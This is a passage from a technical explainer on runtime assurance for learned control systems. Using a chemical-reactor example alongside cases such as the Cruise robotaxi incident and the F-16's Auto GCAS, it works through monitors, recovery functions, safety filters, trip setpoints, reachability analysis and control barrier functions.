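| Recovery on backup power | Works | Weak, because the water pump has no backup supply | Fill: connect the pump to the backup supply |
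| Power failure, first 15 seconds | Stops | Fails, because the valve and pump have no power | Fill: a battery for the monitor, a valve that a spring opens, and a small water tank above the vessel |

Only three of the ten rows have no gap. If the reactor spends 90% of its hours in those three, its coverage is 90% by time but 30% by row. Engineers who quote a single percentage should therefore say whether they counted time or rows.

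Full cooling is weak in charged standby because only the liquid beside the wall gets cold. Suppose the reaction alone would warm the batch by 2.5 °C a minute. With the agitator running, full cooling might remove 6 °C a minute, so the batch would cool by 3.5 °C a minute. With the agitator off, it might remove only 1.5 °C a minute, so the batch would still warm by 1 °C a minute and the recovery function would only delay the accident. Starting from 100 °C, the batch would reach 180 °C in 80 minutes, or sooner because reactions usually speed up as they get hotter.

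Starting the agitator can also be dangerous, because if an ingredient has settled in a layer without reacting, stirring will mix it in all at once. The engineers need to test this with the real ingredients. If the test shows that stirring is unsafe, they will have to forbid anyone to leave a batch in an idle vessel instead.

The second recovery function could be a valve that drops the whole batch into a tank of cold water underneath. This ruins the batch, but it needs neither stirring nor cooling water, and a spring can open the valve without power. It would also serve as a backup for every other row where a batch is present, as long as the tank is full of water and nobody is inside it.

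### Watching the plant or watching the commands

A monitor can watch the state of the plant, the commands from the learned controller, or both. F3269 permits any combination.

A monitor that checks the system's state can detect dangers from any cause. At First Chemical, steam leaked through a closed valve, so a monitor that checked only commands would have missed the problem. As Nagarajan and colleagues point out, a monitor can also keep a drone within a permitted area, height or flight time without checking the controller's output.

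A monitor that checks temperature reacts late, because the heat is already in the vessel by the time the thermometer registers an error. A monitor that checks commands can block a bad one before it has any effect. For example, turning the heater on while the vessel is empty is wrong at any temperature, so the check needs only a level switch and a simple rule.

Many errors are harder to detect from a single command. A command to heat at half power may be harmless for a minute but not when repeated for an hour. To judge such a command, the monitor needs a model of the plant, and the model can be wrong. For the reactor, it makes sense to check commands where a simple rule can determine whether they are safe, and to check the temperature in every mode in which the reactor holds a batch.

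### Switches, filters and shields

When a monitor finds a problem, the system can replace the command, correct it, or keep the controller from choosing it.

| Design | What reaches the plant | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The learned controller's command or the recovery function's | Simple to build and verify | Abrupt, and may flip back and forth |
| Safety filter | The safe command closest to the learned controller's | Interferes as little as possible | Needs an accurate model and more computation |
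| Shield | An action from a list of allowed ones | The controller can train with the same restrictions | The list grows very quickly |

**A switch** suits a plant with one well-understood recovery action. Hobbs and colleagues point out that passengers would dislike a car that intervened only by braking as hard as it could, and that frequent switching can wear out actuators. The usual way to reduce switching is to set one limit for starting recovery and another for returning control. The reactor might start full cooling at 160 °C and return control to the network only at 150 °C, so that a reading wavering around 160 °C doesn't open and close the valve every few seconds.

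**A safety filter** solves a small optimisation problem on each pass round the control loop. It chooses the command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², the squared distance from the desired command, among the commands that keep the system within its safe set. The test for "keep within" usually depends on how fast the system is approaching the boundary. For the reactor, with a boundary at 170 °C, it could be:

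**dT/dt ≤ 0.1 × (170 − T)**

T is the temperature in °C, and dT/dt is its rate of change in °C per minute. The batch may warm by 2 °C a minute at 150 °C, by 0.5 °C a minute at 165 °C, and not at all at 170 °C. If the network commands enough heat at 165 °C to warm the batch by 1.5 °C a minute, the filter cuts the heating until the batch warms by 0.5 °C a minute, while the network remains in control and production continues.

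The filter has no solution if every command breaks the rule. In the unstirred batch, the temperature rises by 1 °C a minute even with the heater off and the cooling valve fully open, so at 165 °C no command can hold the rate to 0.5 °C a minute. A filter therefore still needs a recovery function as a fallback in any mode where this can happen.

**A shield** restricts the controller to actions that engineers have already found to be safe. Shielding is common in reinforcement learning. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of controllers that plan with learned predictions, gives shielding as its representative defence at the stage where the controller acts. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers often use the word loosely, to mean any runtime assurance during training.

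Suppose the reactor's heater can be off, at half power or at full power. The shield's list would allow only "off" in charged standby, and all three settings in production while the batch is cool. With 161 whole-degree temperatures from 20 to 180 °C, ten liquid levels, two agitator states and nine modes, the list needs 28,980 entries. Adding a pressure reading with 100 steps raises this to nearly 2.9 million. Training with a shield also never exposes the network to the consequences of a forbidden action, so the network may behave badly if someone later bypasses the shield.

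For the reactor, a filter makes sense in production because full cooling would spoil a batch unnecessarily. A switch can take over if the filter fails. In standby and maintenance, the allowed list contains only "heater off", which a relay can enforce without a computer.

### Several monitors and an order of priority

A single monitor is easier to verify, but it rarely covers every mode. F3269 allows several monitors and counts their combined coverage. If their recommendations can conflict, an *arbitrator* has to pick one, so that the switch always receives a single instruction. When more than one recovery function is available, the designer must also rank them by priority, and the standard suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk. A recovery function counts as available only if it is operational and applicable to the situation.

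The reactor's order could be:

1. If the maintenance keys are out, keep the heater, agitator and valves still.
2. If the batch is too hot and cooling is working, start the agitator and full cooling.
3. If the batch is still warming two minutes later, or cooling is unavailable, drop it into the tank.

Rule 1 comes first only because maintenance requires an empty vessel. If someone defeated that permissive while the vessel held a hot batch, rule 1 would block the cooling that everyone nearby depended on. Any priority order relies on assumptions like this one, and engineers should write each assumption next to its rule.

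According to Hobbs and colleagues, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system has one recovery manoeuvre, versions for small drones and cargo aircraft may consider three or more, and a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. Systems with several manoeuvres commonly wait until only one would still work, then perform it. A short list of fixed manoeuvres is easier to test in advance than a path computed during flight, and easier for pilots to trust.

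Conflicts between monitors are less well understood. An aircraft might be about to hit the ground, collide with another aircraft and enter a no-fly zone all at once, and the best escape from one danger could lead into another. Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration between monitors as a problem that needs more research. Extra monitors also add false alarms. Five monitors that each give one false alarm a year will interrupt production about five times a year.

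### Why stopping is not always safe

Many vehicles can't use stopping as their recovery function, although designers often choose it because a stationary machine seems harmless. In December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure near Denver, and air traffic controllers could not reach its two pilots. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* reports that Garmin's Autoland system took over, radioed the control tower and landed the aircraft at a nearby airport, in its first real emergency. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take back control. An aeroplane's recovery function may therefore have to find a runway and land, which is far more complicated than opening a valve.

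A spacecraft approaching another in orbit keeps drifting after it turns off its engines, and it may drift into its target. But Hobbs and colleagues show that if its speeds match its position in the right way, it will follow an ellipse around the target without using fuel. The ellipse is twice as long as it is wide. The recovery function can steer the craft onto such an ellipse and then turn the engines off, as long as the whole ellipse is outside the minimum safe distance.

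Sometimes the surroundings determine whether stopping is safe. The German Aerospace Center designed a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves a permitted area. This is acceptable over empty fields, and the system is designed to end the flight before the drone reaches a town. A car can usually stop safely, but one standing in a fast lane at night may cause an accident, so robotaxi designers added a fallback that pulls over to the side of the road.

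### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The taxi braked hard but hit her, and she ended up underneath it.

The taxi stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over out of traffic. The taxi then drove forward about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour, dragging the woman, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

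The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible in one of the taxi's cameras from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

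In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles to update the collision detection software. Its recall notice described the defect as pulling over when the car should remain stationary. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the taxi still on 2 October. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

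The monitor detected a collision and the pull-over manoeuvre worked as its designers intended, but the monitor selected a recovery function that suited a different kind of collision. The coverage formula might not have revealed this error, because staying still was also among the available responses.

Cruise's update corrected the software's response to this kind of collision, but the same mistake can happen in any system that must recognise its situation before it can recover. A more general remedy is to make the safer action the default and require evidence before doing anything else. Let p be the probability that a person is under the car, H the harm of driving forward if someone is there, and W the harm of waiting in the road if nobody is. Driving forward causes less harm on average only if pH < (1 − p)W, or **p < W / (H + W)**. If H is 1,000 times W, the car should move only when the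 chance that somebody is underneath is below about 0.1%. Failing to detect a person doesn't show that the chance is that low, particularly just after a collision and with no camera pointing under the car.

Staying put can also cause harm, because the car may block an ambulance or another vehicle may hit it. W is much larger on a motorway than on a city street, so the same rule would let the car move on weaker evidence there. The designers would need a different threshold for each type of road, and a way to call a human who can look at the camera images.

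### Auto GCAS

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved an unconscious student pilot in 2016, has a single recovery maneuver, a 5 g pull-up. Its monitor only tests whether that pull-up would still clear the ground, so it never has to classify an accident.

Its designers ranked their requirements in an order that may seem strange for a collision-avoidance system. Hobbs and colleagues say that the order was critical to its acceptance:

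| Priority | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | No automatic recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed; the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre |
| 2. Do not interfere | No recovery during landing; the pilot can turn the system off or choose smaller safety buffers |
| 3. Prevent collisions | Recover when the projected path meets the terrain plus a buffer; release control once the aircraft will clear it |

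The rule about failed subsystems exists because the recovery manoeuvre depends on correct data about which way is up. With a faulty navigation unit, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The ban on automatic recovery during aerial refuelling also comes under "do no harm".

In 1995, researchers studied when pilots would consider a recovery premature. They had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds. Pilots should not regard a recovery as a nuisance if the system starts it less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still avoid the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in that time.

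Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which also developed the system, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. On 2 December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* quoted a Lockheed Martin executive who gave the higher figures and announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install it too.

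These counts come from the organisations that built the system, and they don't include needless recoveries or crashes that it failed to prevent. Still, a save is fairly easy to verify, because the system records data on every activation, and an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little other chance of survival. The potential benefit is also large. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an aircraft into the ground while it is still under control. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these, which is probably optimistic because pilots can turn the system off and it is inactive in several modes.

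Because Auto GCAS is inactive during landing, F3269 would forbid a learned controller with no other protection from landing the aircraft.

### Too cautious, or missing when needed

Critics often object that recovery functions activate when nothing is wrong and are unavailable when needed, and there is evidence for both complaints. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

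When real danger is rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor's false-alarm rate is low. Suppose the reactor runs for 8,000 hours a year, a monitor checks it once a minute, and one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm. The monitor then gives 48 false alarms a year. If a real danger occurs once a year, only about one alarm in 49 is genuine, and the operators will soon want to bypass the monitor.

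A recovery function may not be available on every aircraft. A Taiwanese F-16V disappeared on a night mission on 6 January 2026, after its pilot reported a computer fault that prevented him from seeing his flight path or height. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that the aircraft had no Auto GCAS because its older flight controls made installation difficult. Reports from Taiwan suggest that the older jets will not all have it until 2028. Auto GCAS might not have helped, because the same computer fault could have disabled it under the "do no harm" rule.

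Designers can reduce false alarms by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. In the reactor, a doubtful reading could make the filter limit the heating, which loses a few minutes of production, while dropping the batch would require two thermometers to agree. The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, where a false alarm may ruin a mission, with lift doors, which can reopen for no reason many times a day without much harm. F3269 recommends writing the acceptable rate into the system's specification, which requires the designers to choose one.

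At least one recovery function is more likely to be available when the functions depend on different things. If full cooling is unavailable one time in 50 and the drop valve one time in 100, both are unavailable together about one time in 5,000 only if the causes are independent. If both valves open with the same compressed air, one leak can disable them together, and the true figure could be closer to one in 100.

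Engineers also have to check that the recovery functions are ready before filling starts. If neither full cooling nor the drop valve is working, then under F3269's rule the reactor would have to stay out of every mode that involves a batch. Operators can easily comply while the vessel is empty, but once a batch is reacting, they can't leave those modes quickly.

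## Setting the limits at which protection acts

Once a mode has a working monitor and recovery function, the engineers must choose the reading at which the monitor acts. The contents of the example reactor must never exceed 180 °C, but a trip set at 180 °C would allow them to, because the thermometer may read low, the next reading may be minutes away, and the batch keeps warming until the cooling takes effect.

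### The setpoint formula

Let L be the hard limit, e the largest measurement error, r the fastest rate at which the batch can warm, and d the total delay. For a trip with setpoint S, the worst case goes like this:

1. The thermometer reads low, so the batch is already at S + e when the reading reaches S.
2. The batch goes on warming at rate r for a time d, which adds rd.
3. The batch peaks at S + e + rd, which must not exceed L.

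The highest safe setpoint is therefore:

**S = L − e − rd**

The delay lasts until the batch stops warming, which happens after the valve opens. It includes the longest gap between readings, any lag from filtering the signal, the valve's travel time, and the time the water needs to cool the contents. The warming rate has to be the fastest the equipment and ingredients can produce. Plant records are a poor guide to this rate, because a network that has always heated gently may still command full heat later.

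Suppose the thermometer is accurate to within 2 °C, and the reactor behaves as follows in three of its modes:

| Mode | Fastest warming | Total delay | Highest safe setpoint | Peak if the setpoint is 175 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 2 °C a minute | 1.5 minutes | 175 °C | 180 °C |
| Start-up | 8 °C a minute | 1.5 minutes | 166 °C | 189 °C |
| Charged standby | 1 °C a minute | 11.5 minutes | 166.5 °C | 188.5 °C |

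For production, the limit is 180 − 2 − (2 × 1.5) = 175 °C. Start-up has the same delay, but the heater may be at full power, so the batch can gain 12 °C before the cooling takes effect. In charged standby, the heater is off and the batch warms slowly, but the monitor takes a reading only every ten minutes to save battery power, which brings the delay to 11.5 minutes. The engineers can replace the 100 °C placeholder in their requirement for charged standby with 166.5 °C.

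Using the production setpoint in every mode could let the batch exceed its limit by 9 °C in start-up and 8.5 °C in charged standby. A test in production mode would not reveal either problem.

The inputs need checking separately for each mode. If an idle batch could warm by 2.5 °C a minute, the setpoint in charged standby would have to drop to about 149 °C. The measurement error can also change between modes. With the agitator off, a layer of liquid might be 10 °C hotter than the thermometer reading, which would require lowering the setpoint by another 8 °C.

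A low setpoint can interfere with production. A batch that reacts best at 165 °C would spend the end of start-up within 1 °C of the trip. The engineers can raise the setpoint by changing the plant instead of the margin. Limiting the heater so that the batch warms by at most 4 °C a minute raises the start-up setpoint to 172 °C. Taking a reading every minute in charged standby raises the setpoint for that mode to 175.5 °C, but drains the battery faster.

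### Reactions that speed themselves up

The formula assumes a constant rate of warming, but most reactions give off heat faster as they get hotter. A common rule of thumb is that the rate doubles for every 10 °C rise.

Suppose the engineers measured the heating rate of 1 °C a minute in charged standby at 168.5 °C, the highest temperature the batch could have when the reading is 166.5 °C. At a constant rate, the batch would take 11.5 minutes to reach 180 °C. If the rate doubles every 10 °C, it takes about eight minutes, and the batch is above 191 °C by the time the cooling takes effect. The rate of a real reaction can rise even more sharply with temperature, as laboratory measurements after the First Chemical explosion suggested.

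The simplest fix is to set r to the fastest rate at any temperature up to the limit. In this example the rate at 180 °C is about 2.2 °C a minute, which gives a setpoint of 152.5 °C. A calculation that follows the acceleration minute by minute gives 163.3 °C, but its accuracy depends on how well the engineers know the reaction. The setpoints in the table are therefore safe only if the table's rates hold up to 180 °C.

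Cooling can also become too weak. Suppose a more energetic recipe warms itself by 2.5 °C a minute at 160 °C, the rate doubles every 10 °C, and full cooling removes 6 °C a minute. Above about 172.6 °C, the reaction gives off heat faster than the cooling can remove it. A batch at 174 °C is still within its limit, but full cooling can no longer stop its temperature from rising. For this recipe, L should be 172.6 °C and r 6 °C a minute, so the setpoint is 172.6 − 2 − 9 = 161.6 °C.

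### Analytical limit, allowable value and trip setpoint

Nuclear engineers divide the gap between the limit and the setpoint into named parts. NRC's *Reactor Trip System (RTS) Instrumentation* (2004), which explains the trip requirements for Westinghouse reactors, defines the terms below. The values are for the example reactor in production.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | The value that the plant must not exceed | 180 °C |
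| Analytical limit | The true value at which the safety analysis needs protection to start | 177 °C |
| Allowable value | The least cautious setting that a test may find in a trip that still counts as working | 175.5 °C |
| Limiting trip setpoint | The calculated setting, with no extra margin | 175 °C |
| Nominal trip setpoint | The setting with extra margin added | 174.5 °C |

The 3 °C between the first two rows is the warming during the delay. The example divides the 2 °C of measurement error into 1.5 °C for the thermometer and 0.5 °C for drift, the gradual change in the trip unit's setting between tests. The routine test feeds a simulated signal into the trip unit in place of the thermometer, so it can detect drift but not an error in the thermometer. The allowable value must therefore leave room for the thermometer error, which makes it 177 − 1.5 = 175.5 °C.

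If a technician finds the trip set at 174.2 °C, the drift is ordinary, and the technician resets it to 174.5 °C. A trip set at 175.2 °C would still have protected the vessel, but it has drifted further than expected. According to the NRC, staff must then reset it, record the problem and immediately determine whether the channel still works. A trip set at 175.8 °C is beyond the allowable value, so the channel counts as out of service.

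Without a separate allowable value, every small drift past the setpoint would count as a violation, even though the setpoint calculation had already accounted for it. The allowable value also makes it harder to overlook a trip that has drifted too far at every test.

The same document says that three channels are generally enough for a trip if only the protection system uses the measurement, with any two able to trip the reactor. If the control system uses the measurement as well, the plant generally needs four. Suppose the network and the trip share a thermometer that fails and reads 50 °C too low. The network overheats the batch, and the same fault stops that channel from tripping. If a second channel also fails, a three-channel system has only one working channel left and cannot trip the reactor, while a four-channel system has two and still can.

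### Reachability

A setpoint tests one number, but whether the recovery function can still succeed often depends on several. In the reactor, it depends on the temperature and on how fast the temperature is rising. Suppose full cooling acts at once but builds up gradually, so that it reduces the rate of warming by 4 °C a minute during each minute. Here are three batches that are all warming by 8 °C a minute when full cooling starts:

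| Temperature at the start | After 1 minute | After 2 minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 °C | 181 °C | 183 °C | Breaks the limit |
| 173 °C | 179 °C, still warming by 4 °C a minute | 181 °C | Breaks the limit |
| 171 °C | 177 °C, still warming by 4 °C a minute | 179 °C, no longer warming | Safe |

Reachability analysis finds all the unsafe states by working backwards. It starts with the failures, here every state above 180 °C. It then adds every state that leads to a failure one step later whatever the recovery function does, such as 175 °C and warming by 8 °C a minute. In the next round it adds the states that lead to those, such as 173 °C at the same rate. Once the set stops growing, as it usually does, the states outside it form the largest possible safe set.

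*CrossSafe* (2026), which concerns safety filters for robots with different bodies, states the idea as a formula:

**V(s) = sup_π inf_t h(s_t)**

Here h is the margin to failure, which is 180 − T for the reactor. For each recovery policy π, the formula takes the smallest margin at any future time t, and V(s) is the largest such value that any policy can achieve from the state s. If V(s) is negative, failure is inevitable. The batch that starts at 171 °C peaks 1 °C below the limit, so it has V = 1, and the one that starts at 173 °C has V = −1. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out, V is therefore useful as a safety margin, and the direction in which it rises fastest is the best way to escape.

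The plant may not behave as expected, so engineers often treat the calculation as a game. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes a version in which the recovery function acts to maximise the margin while a disturbance acts to minimise it. For the reactor, the worst disturbance might be warm cooling water. If it weakened the cooling by 20%, the batch at 171 °C would peak at 181 °C and no longer be in the safe set.

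The main obstacle is computation. Standard methods divide each variable into steps and store a value for every combination. With 100 steps per variable, two variables need 10,000 values, and six need a trillion. Simulating one fixed recovery from the current state, as the F-16's ground-collision system does, takes less computation. Hobbs and colleagues note that this avoids computing the whole set in advance and adapts more easily to changes in the surroundings, but that the forecast may become less accurate the further ahead it extends.

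Each mode has its own safe set, because the equipment and the possible disturbances differ. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) takes a similar approach for a car, approximating a reachable set that depends on the operating context. The method looks 12 seconds ahead in steps of 0.05 seconds. While the car is moving, the filter looks up the current state and context, then applies the safe command closest to the driver's. A trained model stores the set so that a large problem fits into a small memory, but engineers then have to show that the model is right in every context, which is the kind of assurance problem the filter was supposed to remove.

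### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is another way to keep a system within a safe set. Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In every state x, there must be a command u that the equipment can carry out and that satisfies:

**dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))**

The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The system may therefore approach the boundary quickly from far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. At the boundary, h may not decrease at all.

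The reactor's safety filter in production already follows such a rule. With a boundary at 170 °C, let h = 170 − T and α(h) = 0.1h. When the temperature rises, h falls at the same rate, so the inequality becomes dT/dt ≤ 0.1 × (170 − T). Solving it gives:

**h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−0.1t)**

A batch at 150 °C starts with h = 20. It can be no hotter than 162.6 °C after ten minutes and 169 °C after 30 minutes, and it never reaches 170 °C.

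*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which restricts the system only on the boundary of the set. Some later methods required h never to decrease anywhere. This would be safe but useless for the reactor, because a batch at 150 °C could never get warmer. The function α relaxes the rule inside the set. The paper also shows that a controller obeying the inequality brings the system back to the set if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. At 172 °C, for example, h is −2, so the batch has to cool by at least 0.2 °C a minute.

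The choice of α affects how abruptly the filter intervenes. With α(h) = h, a batch at 165 °C could warm by 5 °C a minute instead of 0.5 °C. It would stay below 170 °C only if the cooling responded instantly. If it kept warming at that rate during the 1.5-minute delay, it would reach 172.5 °C. A barrier function therefore doesn't remove the need for the terms in the setpoint formula. The engineers have to build the delay into the model or set the boundary far enough below 180 °C to allow for the temperature rise it causes.

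The simple form of the rule also requires that the command change dh/dt directly. If the heater warms a metal jacket, which then warms the batch, a new command does not immediately change the batch's rate of warming. The engineers then need a higher-order version of the rule that includes the jacket's temperature.

### Safe sets across transitions

A batch that reads 170 °C is safe in production, where the setpoint is 175 °C. If an operator then selects charged standby, the monitor starts taking readings every ten minutes. The batch may actually be at 172 °C, and 11.5 minutes of warming at 1 °C a minute would take it to 183.5 °C. The batch was outside charged standby's safe set when it entered that mode, even though neither mode's protection is faulty.

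The reactor should therefore enter charged standby only when the reading is below 166.5 °C minus a margin for warming during the transition. If stopping the equipment and confirming the new mode can take two minutes, and the batch may warm by 2 °C in that time, the entry limit is 164.5 °C.

The monitor should switch to the lower of the two modes' setpoints and the shorter of their reading intervals before a transition begins, and keep both until it ends. If the reactor went from charged standby to start-up and the heater came on while the monitor was still taking readings every ten minutes, the batch could warm by 80 °C between readings.

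An entry limit works only for a transition that somebody chooses. A power failure can happen before the batch has cooled. If a transition can happen without permission, the second mode must be able to recover from every state that the first allows. Suppose a power failure delays cooling by 15 seconds while a production batch keeps warming by 2 °C a minute. The batch warms by another 0.5 °C, so the production setpoint has to be 174.5 °C instead of 175 °C, even though the power rarely fails.

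### When control may return

After the recovery function has cooled the batch, the learned controller can usually take over again at a lower temperature than the one that started recovery. Engineers call the gap between the two temperatures hysteresis.

The gap between the temperature at which recovery starts and the temperature at which control returns should be wider than the measurement noise. If each reading can be off by 2 °C in either direction, two readings of a batch at the same temperature can differ by 4 °C. If recovery starts at 175 °C and control returns at 165 °C, the batch has to warm by at least 6 °C before recovery starts again, which takes at least three minutes in production.

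A minimum time in each mode also limits switching. It should delay only the return to the learned controller, never the switch to recovery. Otherwise, a batch that overheats soon after the return would have to wait for cooling.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, turned the return of control into something that engineers can prove safe. SOTER is a programming framework for robots in which every learned or otherwise untrusted component has a safe controller and a monitor that checks the state once per period Δ. It uses two sets, a safe set and a smaller "safer" set inside it:

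- **Switch to the safe controller** if any possible sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ.
- **Return control** when the robot is in the safer set, from which no sequence of commands could take it out of the safe set within 2Δ.

The monitor checks every Δ whether the robot could leave the safe set within 2Δ. If it finds no danger, the safe controller still has one period to act after the next check before the robot can leave the safe set. Looking ahead only one period would leave no such margin. The proof also requires that the safe controller keep the robot in the safe set indefinitely. To ensure that the learned controller regains control, the safe controller must also eventually bring the robot into the safer set and hold it there for at least Δ. The system starts with the safe controller active, so the conditions for switching must be met before the learned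 controller gives its first command. Engineers need to know only the range of commands the learned controller can give, not how it works.

The team tested SOTER on a drone that patrolled a simulated city. On one short course, the untrusted controller alone took an average of 10 seconds but sometimes hit obstacles. The safe controller alone averaged 24 seconds, and SOTER averaged 14 seconds by switching between the two.

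In 104 hours of further simulation, safe controllers took control 109 times to avoid a possible failure, and the untrusted components had control more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had triggered the switch but the computer did not run the safe controller in time. The proof assumes that each program runs on schedule, which the ordinary operating system did not guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes, but they did not test one. The simulations also assumed fixed obstacles at known positions and no wind.

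The gap between the two switching points can be very wide. SOTER lands the drone when the battery charge left after 2Δ of the heaviest possible use might not be enough for a landing, and it doesn't return control until the battery is above 85%. A narrow gap would be pointless here, because a drone that has landed with a nearly empty battery cannot resume its patrol.

For the reactor, a low temperature alone does not justify returning control to the network, because the network has to go through its warm-up again. The engineers could let it compute commands for ten minutes without sending them to the plant, and return control only if the monitor would have accepted all of them.

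### How often the monitor has to check

Working the setpoint formula backwards gives the longest safe interval between readings. Let d₀ be the part of the delay that remains even with continuous readings, which is 1.5 minutes for the reactor. The interval τ must satisfy:

**τ ≤ (L − e − S) / r − d₀**

To use a setpoint of 175 °C in charged standby, the monitor would have to take a reading at least every 1.5 minutes. In start-up, the formula gives a negative interval because the batch gains 12 °C during the 1.5 minutes alone, so no sensor is fast enough to make 175 °C safe.

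Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, derived similar requirements for drones at NASA and proved them with a computer program that checks each step of the logic. Their general rule treats the untrusted controller as a black box and requires proof of three things:

1. The system starts in a safe state, with either the monitor's condition or a separate handover condition true.
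2. While the untrusted controller flies, with checks at least every τ seconds, the system stays safe. Whenever the monitor's condition fails, the handover condition is true.
3. From any state that meets the handover condition, the recovery function keeps the system safe.

A second rule allows the recovery function to hand back control only when the monitor's original condition is true again.

In one example, two drones fly straight towards each other, and the recovery function moves one of them sideways. They must stay more than a distance D apart, either along their path or across it. Each flies at up to V_max, and the drone can accelerate sideways at A. The untrusted controller may remain in charge while the gap is greater than:

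**D + 2V_max × (τ + √(2D/A))**

This has the same structure as the setpoint formula. D is the hard limit, 2V_max is the fastest rate at which the gap can close, and the terms in brackets are the delay. The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by D. With D = 50 metres and A = 4 metres per second squared, that takes 5 seconds. If V_max = 20 metres per second and the monitor checks every second, the drone has to start moving aside when the gap is 50 + 40 × 6 = 290 metres. Each extra second between checks adds 40 metres to that distance.

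The proof also requires τ to be less than √(2D/A), so in this case the sensor must report more than once every 5 seconds. In another example, where one drone follows another, Slagel and colleagues discovered the limit on τ only while working on the proof. A designer who relied on simulations might have missed it. The formula for the two approaching drones has no term for measurement error, so the designer would have to add one.

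In charged standby, the monitor could vary the interval between readings by recalculating it after each one, using the current temperature in place of S. It could safely sleep for 56 minutes at 120 °C, 16 minutes at 160 °C and 6 minutes at 170 °C. This would save battery while the batch is cool and keep the setpoint high. It would also rely more heavily on r, so a cautious engineer would still set a maximum interval.

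*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) trained controllers to choose both the command and the time until the next one. Before each command takes effect, the protection predicts the result at the end of the chosen interval. If the prediction crosses a threshold, a linear backup takes over and uses the shortest interval. The backup computes its command by multiplying each measured deviation by a fixed number, so a large enough deviation would call for more force than the motor can produce. The threshold is therefore set below that deviation, by 1.9 degrees for a pendulum balanced upright.

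In simulations of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a drone moving in a vertical plane, the learned controllers waited 1.45 to 3.5 times as long between commands as a conventional rule. The linear backup lost control of all three systems when it issued commands at a fixed interval equal to the learned controllers' average. When Haroon and colleagues replaced the override with a penalty during training, the controllers had violation rates of up to 35%, compared with none for those with the override.

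The mathematical guarantee applies only to simplified, linear versions of the three systems close to a known resting point, which is much narrower than these results suggest. It fails for a more realistic drone with 12 state variables, because the backup is stable only with intervals up to about 0.037 seconds, and the shortest available was 0.04 seconds. In tests with that drone, the trained controller never triggered the override, even when the drone's mass was 30% higher or lower than expected, so the tests provide little evidence of what would happen if the drone needed the backup.

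A deadline for recovery also limits the interval. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, designed backup controllers that return a system from anywhere in their safe region to a smaller preferred region by a deadline. They use a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the system is from its target and that must shrink at every step. With k steps before the deadline, the fraction by which it must shrink each time is at least:

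**1 − (R_preferred / R_safe)^(2/k)**

R_preferred is the distance from the target to the nearest edge of the preferred region, and R_safe is the distance to the farthest edge of the safe region. If R_preferred is half of R_safe and the deadline is one second, a controller that acts every 20 milliseconds has 50 steps and needs a reduction of 2.7% at each step. One that acts every 120 milliseconds has eight steps and needs a reduction of 16% at each.

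For a model of an aircraft's pitch, the method found controllers with intervals of up to 120 milliseconds for a one-second deadline and up to 300 milliseconds for a 2.5-second deadline. For a balanced pendulum, the controllers with a one-second deadline worked in too small a region to be usable. Engineers who demand a fast recovery may therefore have to accept a smaller safe set or pay for a faster computer.

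The scheme switches between these backup controllers to save computing time, and keeps each one active for at least two steps to prevent rapid switching. Like the guarantee for the learned controllers, the scheme applies only to linear models near a chosen operating point, and Adhikary and Dey tested it only in simulation. Their derivation of the formula also drops a constant that allows for a system swinging further away before it recovers, so the formula alone does not strictly guarantee the deadline.

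## Interlocks that change with the mode

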